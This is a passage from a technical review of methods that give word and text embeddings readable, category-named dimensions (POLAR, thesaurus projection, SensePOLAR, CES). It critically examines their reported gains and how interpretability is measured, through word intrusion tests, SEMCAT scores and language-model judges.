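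Artetxe and colleagues raised GloVe's score on SimLex-999 from 0.407 to 0.515 with α = −0.85, and word2vec's from 0.442 to 0.478 with α = −0.70. They picked α on the test data, so these figures are upper limits. Still, none of these methods uses a list of opposites, and all of them improve GloVe's scores. POLAR's gains may therefore be unrelated to the meaning of its dimensions. Mathew and colleagues could easily have tested this by replacing the 1,468 antonym pairs with the same number of random pairs, but they do not report doing so.

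Analogies fit this explanation less well. In the experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, lower values of α worked better for semantic analogies and higher values for syntactic ones. POLAR seems to reduce accuracy more on semantic analogies. In the BiImp comparison, POLAR's Google News vectors scored 60.0% on semantic questions and 70.8% on syntactic ones, while Artetxe and colleagues measured 76.5% and 74.9% for the original vectors, possibly with a different vocabulary. Many semantic questions are about countries and cities, which an antonym list rarely contrasts, so the directions that separate them may have little scatter and get too much weight.

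Newer embeddings may not gain as much from whitening. According to *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), whitening generally did not help fine-tuned models on sentence similarity. Whitening made the embeddings of the language model LLaMA 2 almost perfectly even, but greater evenness did not necessarily improve task performance.

### Projection onto thesaurus averages

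Projecting GloVe vectors onto the average vectors of 300 thesaurus groups causes the clearest damage. Şenel and colleagues used this projection as a baseline for the modified GloVe training. For a second baseline, they projected the same vectors onto those of 300 random words and averaged the results over ten draws.

| Task | GloVe | Projection onto random words | Projection onto thesaurus averages | Alignment during training |
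|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (average of 13 tests) | 0.552 | 0.115 | 0.252 | 0.579 |
| Semantic analogies (%) | 78.9 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 80.0 |
| Syntactic analogies (%) | 64.1 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 63.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (%) | 72.6 | 51.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 |

Alignment during training improved scores on 12 of the 13 similarity tests. Projection onto the thesaurus averages sharply lowered scores on similarity and analogy tests but raised accuracy on film reviews by almost five points.

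The rise on film reviews is probably not real. Elsewhere in the paper, Şenel and colleagues report 77.3% for what appear to be the same original vectors, 77.5% for 200 dimensions and 77.3% for 400. The 72.6% baseline is well below all three. If 77.3% is the right baseline, projection left sentiment accuracy unchanged, and alignment during training added about one point, or about 17 of the 1,743 test reviews. The contrast with the cosine-based tests is just as strong with either baseline.

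Similarity collapses because the group averages share a large common component. Averaging word vectors preserves the component they all share and partly cancels the rest. In the GloVe vectors that Mu and Viswanath examined, the average of all vectors is 38% as long as a typical word vector. For a group of 100 words with nothing else in common, this shared component would make up about 94% of the group average's squared length. Words in a thesaurus group have more in common, so the real share is lower, but the 300 averages must still overlap heavily.

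Suppose that all 300 averages have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Projection then multiplies the shared direction's part of the inner product by 150.5 and every other direction's part by 0.5. If two word vectors of length 1 each have a value of 0.2 along the shared direction and their remaining parts are at right angles, their cosine rises from 0.04 to 0.93. Nearly all words end up looking alike, and the answer to an analogy question depends on the small differences that remain.

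The losses also match the experiments with α. Projection resembles a positive α, which hurts semantic analogies more than syntactic ones. After projection, the semantic score fell by 84% and the syntactic score by 69%.

### Why a retrained classifier can hide the damage

Unlike a cosine, a retrained classifier can adjust its weights to the new coordinates. In the example with two words, suppose that a classifier separates them by the sign of x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). After projection the coordinates are s₁ = x₁ and s₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the same quantity is

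x₁ − x₂ = 1.75s₁ − 1.25s₂

A classifier retrained on the scores can learn the weights 1.75 and −1.25 and make exactly the same decisions as the old one, although the transformation changed the cosine from 0 to 0.51. When POLAR uses many pairs, the new weights are also interpretable. If the old classifier computes v · x, one suitable weight for "cold–hot" is v · cold − v · hot, the difference between the old classifier's scores for the two words.

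Artetxe and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences with two programs. One compared the sentences' average word vectors by cosine, and the other was a neural network that first applied its own linear transformation to the word vectors. Setting α to 0.5 for GloVe lowered the cosine program's score by 18.2 points and the network's by only 3.7.

The number of pairs POLAR needs differs between tasks for the same reason. Mathew and colleagues matched the original accuracy on film reviews with about 200 pairs, but needed close to 600 for analogies. Separating favourable from unfavourable reviews takes a single direction, so a classifier can succeed as long as the map keeps something close to it. Cosines depend on all directions, and the map still weights them very unevenly with 600 pairs. Even if the pairs' directions were random, the largest weight in WWᵀ would be about 34 times the smallest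 with 600 pairs, and about 7 times with 1,468.

Sparse methods also do well at classification but poorly on tests of vector geometry, such as similarity and analogies. In the tests by Şenel and colleagues, SPINE had an average similarity score of 0.207 and answered 12.6% of analogy questions correctly, but it classified 74.1% of film reviews correctly. Word2Sense, whose 2,250 dimensions stand for word senses, answered 16.5% of the analogies correctly and had the highest film review accuracy of all the methods, 81.3%, though it was trained on about three times as much text.

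Retraining fails if the map has sent the direction the task depends on to zero, and it can fail if the map has made that direction very faint. Recovering a faint direction takes large weights, which classifiers usually penalize. This may be why projection onto random words reduced sentiment accuracy to 51.8%, close to guessing, even though projecting onto 300 word vectors in a 300-dimensional space normally loses no information. Şenel and colleagues do not explain that result.

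Work on compressing modern text embeddings supports the distinction between retrained classifiers and tasks that use cosine similarity, but it also shows differences among the cosine-based tasks. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few dimensions of each vector. For a model with 3,584 dimensions, a retrained classifier did almost as well with eight, while document search by cosine similarity had already lost 1.5 points at 512. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), search with the same model began to suffer at 1,024 dimensions, but sentence similarity and clustering scores stayed nearly flat down to 256. Search requires ranking the right document above many close competitors, so small errors in the cosines probably matter more there than in a test that includes both very similar and very different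 sentences.

The original cosines can be arbitrary, so changing them does not always make them worse. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this arbitrariness for some linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to neural networks. Agreement with human ratings is therefore a better standard than agreement with the original cosines. POLAR improved GloVe's agreement with human ratings, while projection onto thesaurus averages made it much worse.

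Someone who has the matrix W can also correct the similarities without giving up the readable scores. If the columns of W are linearly independent, the corrected inner product of two score vectors s and t is

sᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹t

For the projected words in the example, with scores (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), this gives −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, the original value. With as many categories as dimensions, the correction restores every cosine exactly. With 133 categories in 300 dimensions, it removes the distortion within the 133 directions that the map kept, but it cannot recover the information in the other 167. A search system that needs that information can also store the original vectors and use the category scores only to explain its results.

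## How interpretability is measured

Researchers call a dimension "interpretable" when its top words belong together, when its name fits those words, or when it helps people understand what a program did. Most of their tests measure only the first property, coherence. If the top words on a dimension called "Hormone" are all names of enzymes, the dimension is coherent but its name is wrong. A dimension can also be coherent and well named and still not help a doctor who wants to know why a program misread a report.

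### Lists of top-ranked words

The quickest check is to read the words with the highest values on a dimension. Jha and colleagues did this for four medical terms. They found the dimension on which each term scored highest and listed that dimension's top words, before and after the transformation:

| Term | Category space | Original CBOW vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes mellitus | diabetes insipidus; diabetes complications; diet therapy; digestive system diseases | whiplash injuries; youth sports; abdominal fat; two biochemical terms |
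| Indomethacin | endothelin-1; endothelins; endothelin-1; endotoxemia; endothelin-converting enzymes | acute kidney injury; acute disease; oral administration; septic abortion; acidosis |
| Alzheimer disease | amyotrophic lateral sclerosis; amyloidosis; familial amyloidosis; amyloid neuropathies; familial amyloid neuropathies | AC133 antigen; acinar cells; ablation techniques; abducens nerve diseases; acinar cells |
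| Insulin | insulin antagonists; insulin-like growth factor binding proteins 1 and 2; lactation; lactation disorders | alpha-MSH; artemia; anabolic agents; antithyroid agents; appetite |

Jha and colleagues call the groupings in the original vectors more or less arbitrary and those in the category space coherent. But the terms in each list from the category space are also close together alphabetically. Meaning explains part of this, since related terms such as "diabetes insipidus" and "diabetes complications" often share a word. It doesn't explain why "diet therapy", a treatment, appears on a dimension they identify as "Disease or Syndrome". Even if one medical term in twenty began with "di", four terms picked independently would all do so only about six times in a million.

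The original vectors show the same pattern. Three of the four CBOW lists contain only terms filed under "a". GloVe's list for Alzheimer disease also includes "abducens nerve diseases" and "acinar cells". That would be a strange coincidence for two separately trained embeddings unless alphabetical order played a role. The CBOW list for diabetes mixes terms from both ends of the alphabet, perhaps because the program read each article's MeSH terms in alphabetical order, one article after another. "Youth sports" at the end of one list would then often be close to "abdominal fat" at the start of the next, and terms with similar spellings would get similar vectors whatever they mean. This is a guess, because Jha and colleagues do not describe the order of the terms in their training text.

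The table has other problems. "Endothelin-1" appears twice in one list, although a ranking of the vocabulary contains each term once. The text gives migraine as the second example, but the table has indomethacin, a painkiller. If diabetes and Alzheimer disease both score highest on "Disease or Syndrome", their lists should be identical, because each dimension has only one set of top words. Jha and colleagues name the dimension only for diabetes, so Alzheimer disease may score highest on another.

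The lists are therefore very weak evidence that the map works. The accuracy on semantic types is much better evidence, since it covers the whole vocabulary. Jha and colleagues conclude that their embeddings come close to human intuition, but they did not ask anyone to judge the dimensions.

Even without such errors, top-word lists can mislead, because the researcher chooses which dimensions to print and readers who expect a theme can easily find one. A list can also be coherent but unrelated to the categories people care about. After rotating Russian embeddings, Zobnin found dimensions for surnames and fairy-tale characters, but also for capital letters, punctuation problems and the user names of Wikipedia authors.

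### The word intrusion test

Word intrusion measures interpretability by whether people can find the word that doesn't belong in a group, rather than by the researcher's impression. The test was developed for topic models, programs that look for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but highly probable in another, so people could not spot it merely because it was rare. Nearly everyone picks "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people can only guess at the intruder in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

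The questions covered three kinds of topic model and two collections of text, and eight online workers answered each one. The model that was usually best at predicting unseen documents had the least readable topics. A model can therefore fit text well without having readable dimensions, and this also applies to word embeddings.

A single out-of-place word among a topic's top words can give the topic a very low score. Shown the words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, but "taxis" was one of the topic's own top words. At most one worker found the real intruder, even though the other four words form an obvious group.

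Şenel and colleagues used the test on GloVe and on their modified version, which aligns each dimension with a thesaurus category during training. They wrote one question for each of the 300 dimensions in each embedding, using four of the dimension's top words and one intruder, a word with a low value on that dimension. Five people answered all 600 questions in mixed order, without knowing which embedding a question came from. On average, they found 85 of the 300 intruders for GloVe and 212 for the aligned vectors, compared with the 60 expected from guessing.

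The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Participants' scores ranged from 78 to 97 for GloVe and from 170 to 242 for the aligned vectors. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about 10% of the GloVe questions and 63% of the aligned-vector questions. The 63% figure would put the aligned vectors near the level of a decent topic model, since average word intrusion accuracy in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) was between 70% and 80%.

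But some of the gain could have come from how common the words were. Şenel and colleagues do not mention matching the intruder's frequency to that of the other words. The aligned dimensions often have familiar thesaurus words at the top, so an intruder from a vocabulary of 50,000 words may be the only unfamiliar one. Spelling can also reveal the intruder. Anyone could pick out "whiplash injuries" from the amyloid terms without knowing any medicine, and Chang and colleagues told their workers to ignore spelling.

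Large vocabularies make the test harder. Prouteau and colleagues tested two sparse embeddings of 323,000 French words on 19 master's students in language technology. Each question showed three of a dimension's top words and an intruder, such as "Intel", "microprocessor", "processor" and "to keep". The students confidently identified the intruder in only 36% of cases for one embedding and 35% for the other, and in another 20% to 25% they hesitated between it and one other word. Their answers agreed only moderately better than chance, with kappas of 0.26 and 0.21. Earlier tests of one of these methods used a vocabulary of 15,000 words, which leaves far fewer rare words that could appear among a dimension's top words.

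Someone who can find the intruder has recognised a group, but may not be able to name it. Participants never see the dimension's label, so the modified GloVe's "Taste" dimension would pass easily even if its top words were all Polish cities.

The test also checks each dimension separately, so two dimensions can both pass even if they represent the same thing. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second test, topic word mixing. A person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. In half of the questions, four words come from one topic and four from another very similar topic, so guessing is right half the time.

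Ten philosophy students gave almost 4,000 answers to the two kinds of question about topics from philosophy of science journals. The word mixing results seemed to follow an automatic measure of diversity, the share of distinct words among the topics' top words. The word intrusion results did not always agree with automatic coherence scores, even though every intruder matched the topic's words in frequency. Word mixing would suit medical categories well. If people could not tell the top words of "Pharmacologic Substance" and "Hormone" apart, the map would have two names for practically the same dimension.

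Even human tests can rank the same models differently. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, one neural topic model did better in word intrusion, but a version of an older model got higher direct ratings for its word groups. A single human test is therefore not a definitive measure either.

### The interpretability score

A word intrusion test needs several people to judge each dimension, so Şenel and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute. They reason that people interpret a dimension by looking for a group its extreme words could belong to. A program can do the same if it has a large enough collection of groups. For this they use SEMCAT, the same 110 word lists they used to build their map.

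For dimension i and category j, the score at the positive end is

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

where Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, nⱼ the number of these words, and Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ) the set of the λnⱼ highest words on the dimension. The program does the same for the lowest words and keeps the larger value. A dimension's score is its highest score for any category, and an embedding's score is the average over its dimensions. The parameter λ controls how strict the test is. With λ = 1, a category of 50 words must fill the top 50 places to score 100. With λ = 5, it is enough for all of them to be in the top 250.

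For example, take a category "metals" with only four words, "copper", "iron", "tin" and "zinc", and a dimension whose top words are, in order:

copper, zinc, mine, iron, drill, coal, tin, ore

With λ = 1, the program checks the first four words, finds three metals and gives a score of 75. With λ = 2, it checks all eight and gives 100. If "tools" is a category of four words, including "drill", that category scores 0 with λ = 1 and 25 with λ = 2. The dimension therefore scores 75 or 100, depending on λ.

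This calculation does not use the dimension's name. The score would be the same if a map had labelled this dimension "tools", because the program keeps whichever category fits best. Like word intrusion, the score measures coherence. Testing the labels would require comparing each dimension only with the category it is named after.

Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5. They also repeated the calculation with only 30 of the 110 categories, drawn at random ten times:

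| Embedding | Score with 30 categories | Score with all 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Projection onto category averages | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Bhattacharyya map | 38.9 | 71.3 |

Random numbers score above zero because each dimension has 220 chances to match a category, one at each end for every category. A single chance match in a category of 20 words gives a score of 5. Against this baseline, GloVe's score of 12.0 means that its dimensions correspond only weakly to SEMCAT's categories, although they might match groups that SEMCAT lacks.

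Later versions change what counts as a match. A dimension with only birds at the top is perfectly readable, but it gets a low score if the closest category is a list of 100 animals. In their work on the modified GloVe, Şenel and colleagues therefore let the program look for part of a category:

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 × max |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λn)| / n, for n from n_min to nⱼ

With n_min = 5 and λ = 5, five birds among the top 25 words are enough for a score of 100. As published, the formula has no upper limit, so ten birds would give 200. The program may cap the value, but the paper doesn't mention a cap. Scores from this version are much higher than those in the table and not comparable with them. GloVe, for example, scores 29.2.

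Ficsor and Berend object that taking the best category for every dimension is too optimistic. For each category, they instead take the dimension that encodes it most strongly, according to the distance between the distributions, and then average the scores over the categories. At λ = 5, GloVe scored 10.4 and the maps between 65.0 and 66.7. This version makes embeddings with different numbers of dimensions easier to compare, but it measures how well the categories are covered rather than how interpretable each dimension is. An embedding with 110 interpretable dimensions and 190 meaningless ones could score 100, because the score excludes dimensions that are not the strongest for any category.

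### Scoring a space with the categories that built it

The Bhattacharyya map's score of 71.3 is partly circular, because Şenel and colleagues chose the weights so that SEMCAT's words would rank high on their dimensions and then tested whether those words did. The comparison with GloVe is also unfair, because GloVe was trained without SEMCAT's word lists.

The results for 30 categories suggest how much this matters. In that test, only 30 of the map's 110 dimensions can still match their own category. If these 30 average 71.3, as all 110 did before, the other 80 must average about 27 for the overall score to be 38.9. A dimension thus loses more than half of its score when its own category is missing from the test. However, 27 is still about three times GloVe's 8.4, so the map does make the dimensions more coherent. Even this estimate is not fully independent of the missing categories, because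 SEMCAT's lists overlap. For example, one is called "Science" and another "Sciences".

Holding back words is a cleaner solution. In Ficsor and Berend's retrieval test, 44.3% of held-out words were in the top 5n of their category's dimension, while the same Bhattacharyya map scored 65.0 when no words were held back. With the strictest setting, the figures were 15.6% and 35.3. The two tests differ in some details, but the results were clearly lower for held-out words. The retrieval test also checks the label, because a held-out metal has to rank high on the dimension called "metals", not just on any dimension.

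Scoring with a second resource also reduces the circularity. Şenel and colleagues built the modified GloVe from Roget's Thesaurus and scored it with SEMCAT, so the program couldn't just memorise the test lists. The two resources still aren't independent, because any two collections of everyday English words will both have groups for food, family and war.

Their experiment also included a more useful control than random numbers. Projecting GloVe onto the vectors of 300 random words raised its score from 29.2 to 47.6, half the improvement from projecting onto the thesaurus averages, without using any categories. This happens because a dimension that measures closeness to "trumpet" will have other instruments among its top words, and SEMCAT probably has a list for those. Such a dimension is readable in a way, since one could call it "similar to trumpet". Studies that claim a benefit from expert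 categories should therefore show that their methods outperform this control, not only the original embedding.

### Why rotation cannot raise Zobnin's total

Some measures need neither people nor word lists. For an embedding in which every word vector has length 1, Zobnin defines the interpretability of dimension k as

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢₖ is word i's value on the dimension. The sum is large if similar words have similar values there. If W now stands for the table of all word vectors, as in his paper, and G = WᵀW, this is the k-th diagonal entry of G². A rotation Q turns G² into QᵀG²Q. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, stays the same under this operation, so the total over all dimensions is the same for every rotation. A rotation can make one dimension better only at the expense of others.

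The toy vectors for insulin, glucagon and aspirin from the beginning show the effect. After dividing them by 5 to give them length 1, the measure gives these values:

| | First dimension | Second dimension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation ("medicine", "hormone") | 2.92 | 2.08 | 5.00 |
| After the rotation (no labels) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The measure is highest for an axis without a label. Insulin scores 1 on it, glucagon 0.96 and aspirin 0.28, so the axis mainly captures what the three words have in common. In general, the measure is highest along the direction in which the vectors are largest overall, whether or not people have a word for that direction. Zobnin left the comparison with human judgement to later work.

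The result applies only to this measure, which adds up contributions from every word and every dimension. Rotation can still improve word intrusion and SEMCAT scores on many dimensions at once, because they depend only on each dimension's extreme words. For instance, Park and colleagues' rotation raised word2vec's SEMCAT-based score in the BiImp comparison. Şenel and colleagues point out that the measure Park and colleagues used is effectively proportional to Zobnin's. They also caution that numbers calculated entirely from the embedding may not reflect how people interpret it.

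### POLAR's test with people

Mathew and colleagues showed their participants the names of the dimensions. They picked 100 words at random and took the five pairs of opposites with the largest absolute POLAR scores for each. To these they added five random pairs from the lower half of the ranking. Three people then chose the five pairs that best described the word. Mathew and colleagues ranked the pairs by the number of votes and checked whether the top k were all among POLAR's five:

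| k | All top k among POLAR's five | By chance | The k-th pair, if all earlier ones were | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.500 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.083 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.024 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The second column falls from 0.876 to 0.086, and Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR matches people well only on the first two pairs. But much of the fall occurs because all k pairs have to match at once. The fourth column, calculated from the second, corrects for this. It also falls, but even the fifth pair matches more than twice as often as it would by chance.

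The participants agreed on only 2.4 of the five pairs on average. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the average overlap between two participants or the average number of pairs that all three chose. Two people choosing at random would share 2.5 pairs, so the first reading would mean that participants agreed no better than chance, which would be hard to reconcile with their clear preference for POLAR's pairs. The second reading is more likely, and chance would then give 1.25. Either way, people differ a good deal about which opposites describe a word, so no model can match all of them.

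The study comes closer to testing the labels than word intrusion does, but it was fairly easy to pass. The five wrong answers were pairs on which the word scored low, so a rough sense of relevance was enough. Participants also didn't have to decide which end of a pair the word was closer to. For "Alaska", they could have chosen "cold–hot" even if POLAR had placed Alaska at the hot end.

### Language models as judges

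Language models can now take the test in place of people. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared human and model judges on sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. These networks convert a language model's internal vectors into longer, sparse vectors, whose dimensions are called latents. Since a latent responds to words in context, the test uses short passages instead of single words. The judge sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that does not.

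On 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, ranked the latents in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. This is high given that each latent's human score came from only 10 to 20 questions. With 15 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. On a smaller set with two human judges, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of the intruders.

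Paulo and Belrose were the human judges, and they knew what latents tend to look like, so other people might have agreed less with the models. The latents also came from a single small language model. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) uses language models to assess the topic words of topic models and how well the topics fit the documents, and checks these measures with adversarial tests. Neither study covers dimensions of word embeddings, but lists of single words should be easier to judge than passages.

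A capable model might find a dimension coherent that looks random to most people, because it knows, for example, that alpha-MSH is a hormone. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of this, since people usually rated the latents as more interpretable than the models did. Newer models know much more, so the comparison needs repeating. For medical categories, though, an expert judge is arguably the right one, because the people who use UMLS are experts too.

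Sampling the passages from different levels of activation revealed a weakness of all tests based on top words. People found 78% of the intruders when the passages came from the highest tenth of a latent's values, compared with 65% overall. A dimension can therefore be clear at the top of its scale and vague further down. Word intrusion doesn't test the middle of the scale, where most words fall on most dimensions. Someone who reads that insulin scores 0.35 on "Pharmacologic Substance" is relying on that untested part.

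Language models could also check labels at little expense. In a common test for latents, a judge reads a short explanation and predicts which passages will activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose argue against using this test to measure interpretability, because a bad explanation can make a clear latent look obscure. In a category space, this sensitivity to bad explanations is useful, because the names come from experts and are part of what needs testing. If a judge cannot predict from the name "Hormone" which words score high, the mapping has a fault.

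### Whether the scores help anyone

Practical use has the least evidence. Mathew and colleagues give one example, a classifier that separates articles on Christianity from articles on atheism. They took one article of each kind and ran LIME, a program that estimates which features mattered most for a single decision. The features it identified included "criminal–pastor" and "faithful–nihilistic", which sound more informative than "dimension 57".

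But nobody tested whether these explanations helped readers predict the classifier's next decision or notice a mistake. Even the sign of a score is easy to misread. According to the text, the Christian article has a score of −0.15 on "criminal–pastor", which means the article leans towards "pastor". In the figure, the atheist article has the −0.15 and the Christian one has 0.36.

A proper test would give one group of people the named scores and another group the original vectors or only the text. Both groups would predict what the classifier does with new articles, including some it gets wrong. If the first group did no better, the names would not be helping people understand the classifier, even if the top words were coherent.

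Work on language models suggests that this standard is hard to meet. If people or models understood what the latents measure, one could replace the latents' real values with predicted ones and the language model would keep working. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this replacement had mostly negative results.

Correcting a model requires more still, because changing a score must change the model's behaviour in the way the name suggests. AlignSAE's named relations passed a test of this kind. The gender direction in static embeddings has a clear and fitting name, but after hard debiasing removed it from neutral words, a classifier could still recover most of their gender associations.

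## From single words to words in context and whole texts

*Beyond the Guesswork*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, gives the example of "RA", which in a medical note usually means rheumatoid arthritis but can also mean the right atrium of the heart or the renal artery. A static embedding has a single vector for all three meanings, roughly a weighted average of the vectors they would have had separately. A linear map can't undo the averaging, because it gives the averaged vector the same weighted average of the separate vectors' scores. If 80% of the occurrences mean the disease and 20% mean one of the body parts, a perfect map would give "RA" 0.8 on "Disease or Syndrome" and 0.2 on a category for body parts, even in a note about heart surgery.

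BERT and similar models use the surrounding sentence to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. To build a category map for these vectors, a researcher needs examples of words in sentences instead of word lists.

### Supersenses as categories

In *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, Ficsor and Berend (2021) adapted the Hellinger map they had built for GloVe. Their categories are 45 supersenses, WordNet's broad groups of entries, such as "noun.body", "noun.event" and "verb.motion". The examples come from SemCor, a collection of English texts annotated with WordNet senses. The program computes its weights from these occurrences the same way it previously did from word lists.

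The main change is to whiten the vectors first, which largely fixes the weakness of treating dimensions one at a time. In the earlier example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, the weights now come close to the best possible direction instead of leaving out the second dimension.

An optional step before whitening rewrites each vector as a combination of a few out of 3,000 basis vectors. A last step raises the scores of supersenses that are frequent in SemCor. To predict a word's supersense, the program simply picks its highest score. On 6,798 annotated occurrences from four test sets, the percentages of correct predictions were:

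| Model | Map from dense vectors | Map from sparse vectors | Classifier on 45 principal components | Classifier on the original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 65.0 | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
| BERT large, cased | 63.7 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 73.3 |
| DistilBERT, cased | 62.9 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 63.3 | 70.1 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| SenseBERT base | 66.1 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.5 |

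The map clearly beats principal component analysis with the same number of dimensions. It is harder to judge how much the map improves on always choosing a word's most common supersense, which is often a strong baseline, because Ficsor and Berend do not report that result. Their overall figures also include words with only one supersense, so those figures do not measure how well the map separates senses.

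Like the map, the logistic regression classifier in the last column multiplies the vector by a matrix and produces one score for each of the 45 supersenses. Its scores are therefore just as readable as the map's, although Ficsor and Berend treat it as an upper limit that works on unreadable vectors. For BERT base, it is also right nine percentage points more often. When there are plenty of labelled examples, I see little reason in these results to prefer distances between distributions to an ordinary classifier.

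Sparse vectors improved every model's score by 2 to 10 points across the versions tested. They also give the map about four times as many weights per category as BERT base's 768 dimensions, and Ficsor and Berend did not train the classifier on the sparse vectors. SenseBERT did best in every column. Its training had included supersenses, so this is another case of aligning a model with categories early.

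XLM-RoBERTa covers many languages, and a map built from English examples also worked on three sentences in German, Hungarian and Japanese, always ranking the expected supersense among the top three. In the German version of "Your best teacher is your last mistake", the expected label for "teacher" was "noun.cognition", presumably because the use is figurative. The map ranked "noun.person" first and "noun.cognition" third.

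### Opposites defined by sense

"Right" is the opposite of "wrong" in one sense and of "left" in another. POLAR has only one vector for the word, so it cannot distinguish the two senses. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines each scale by two opposite senses. WordNet has more than 6,000 such pairs, and SensePOLAR uses the 1,763 that have example sentences for both senses. BERT computes a vector for the word in each example, and the average of these vectors represents the sense. The remaining steps are the same as in POLAR, except that SensePOLAR also subtracts the average word's scores, because BERT's vectors all point in broadly similar directions.

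Nobody has to mark the sense of the word being scored, since its vector already depends on the sentence. "Coal" and "snow" were far apart on the "black–white" scale for colour but neutral on the one for ethnicity. The weak point is the number of examples. Engler and colleagues found that one suitable sentence was usually enough, but a vector from one sentence also reflects whatever else that sentence is about. They got poor results for rare senses and with bad examples.

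To test performance, they fine-tuned BERT on a task, transformed its output and retrained only the final layer. On SQuAD 1.1, a test of finding answers in a passage, exact matches fell from 86.92% to 86.85%. On the GLUE collection of language tasks, nine of eleven scores fell, one rose and one stayed the same. Most changes were small, but the correlation for sentence similarity dropped from 89.0 to 84.2. As with POLAR, small changes are to be expected when the map has more scales than the original has dimensions and the final layer can adapt. On three news classification tasks with two classifiers each, five of six accuracies fell, though their table marks one of these falls, from 0.891 to 0.848, as a rise.

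In these tasks, the transformed vector often belongs to a special marker that BERT uses to summarise the text, rather than to a word. This makes the scale names less reliable. The scales that best separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews included sensible ones, such as "unpleasant–pleasant" and "tasteless–tasteful", but also "endemic–cosmopolitan". BERT was also more likely to classify a review as negative if it scored as "sharp" rather than "dull", the reverse of what most readers would expect.

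Engler and colleagues repeated POLAR's human evaluation on 15 words. The method's top scale was among those people chose in 87.6% of cases, the same as for POLAR. Both of its top two scales were among them in 55.8% of cases according to the paper's table, or 65% according to its text, compared with 66.7% for POLAR. In a second test, better suited to the method, participants saw a word's ten strongest scales, with its scores on them, and had to decide which of two senses the word had. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the examples were hand-picked.

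Some scores are odd. "Doctor" scores far towards "guilty" on the "innocent–guilty" scale, perhaps because texts mention guilty doctors more often than innocent ones. This score is useful to someone checking a model for bias, but it would mislead anyone who takes it as a fact about doctors.

### Comparing a text with the names of concepts

Sentence embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, so the simplest way to map a text onto categories is to embed each concept's name with the same model and use the cosine between the two vectors as the text's score for that concept. Simhi and Markovitch (2022) call this method CES in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals. For vectors of length 1, it is a projection onto category vectors, the baseline missing from the 2018 medical experiment.

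The concepts are Wikipedia categories, which form a hierarchy with 37 categories on the first level, 706 on the second and 3,467 on the third. Using a whole level would give a medical text thousands of irrelevant dimensions. CES can instead adapt the list to a set of sample texts:

1. It starts with the 37 broadest categories.
2. It scores the sample texts and finds the category with the highest average score.
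3. It adds the most suitable subcategories of that category.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the list is long enough, 768 categories in the main experiments.

If the texts have class labels, the program also prioritises categories that match texts from different classes, since these categories need finer distinctions. For "This is now a very contagious virus", the top concepts were "Viruses", "Disease outbreaks" and "Virus taxonomy". Because the categories are adapted to each collection of texts, two collections have different dimensions and their scores can't be compared directly.

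Simhi and Markovitch first trained some classifiers on the original vectors and others on the concept scores, then checked how often their predictions agreed. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, agreement ranged from 61% on a set of 20 newsgroups to 96% on BBC news. Accuracy was 11.6 percentage points lower with the concept scores on the newsgroups and less than four points lower on the other six collections. They left out sentiment tasks because the categories don't cover what those tasks need.

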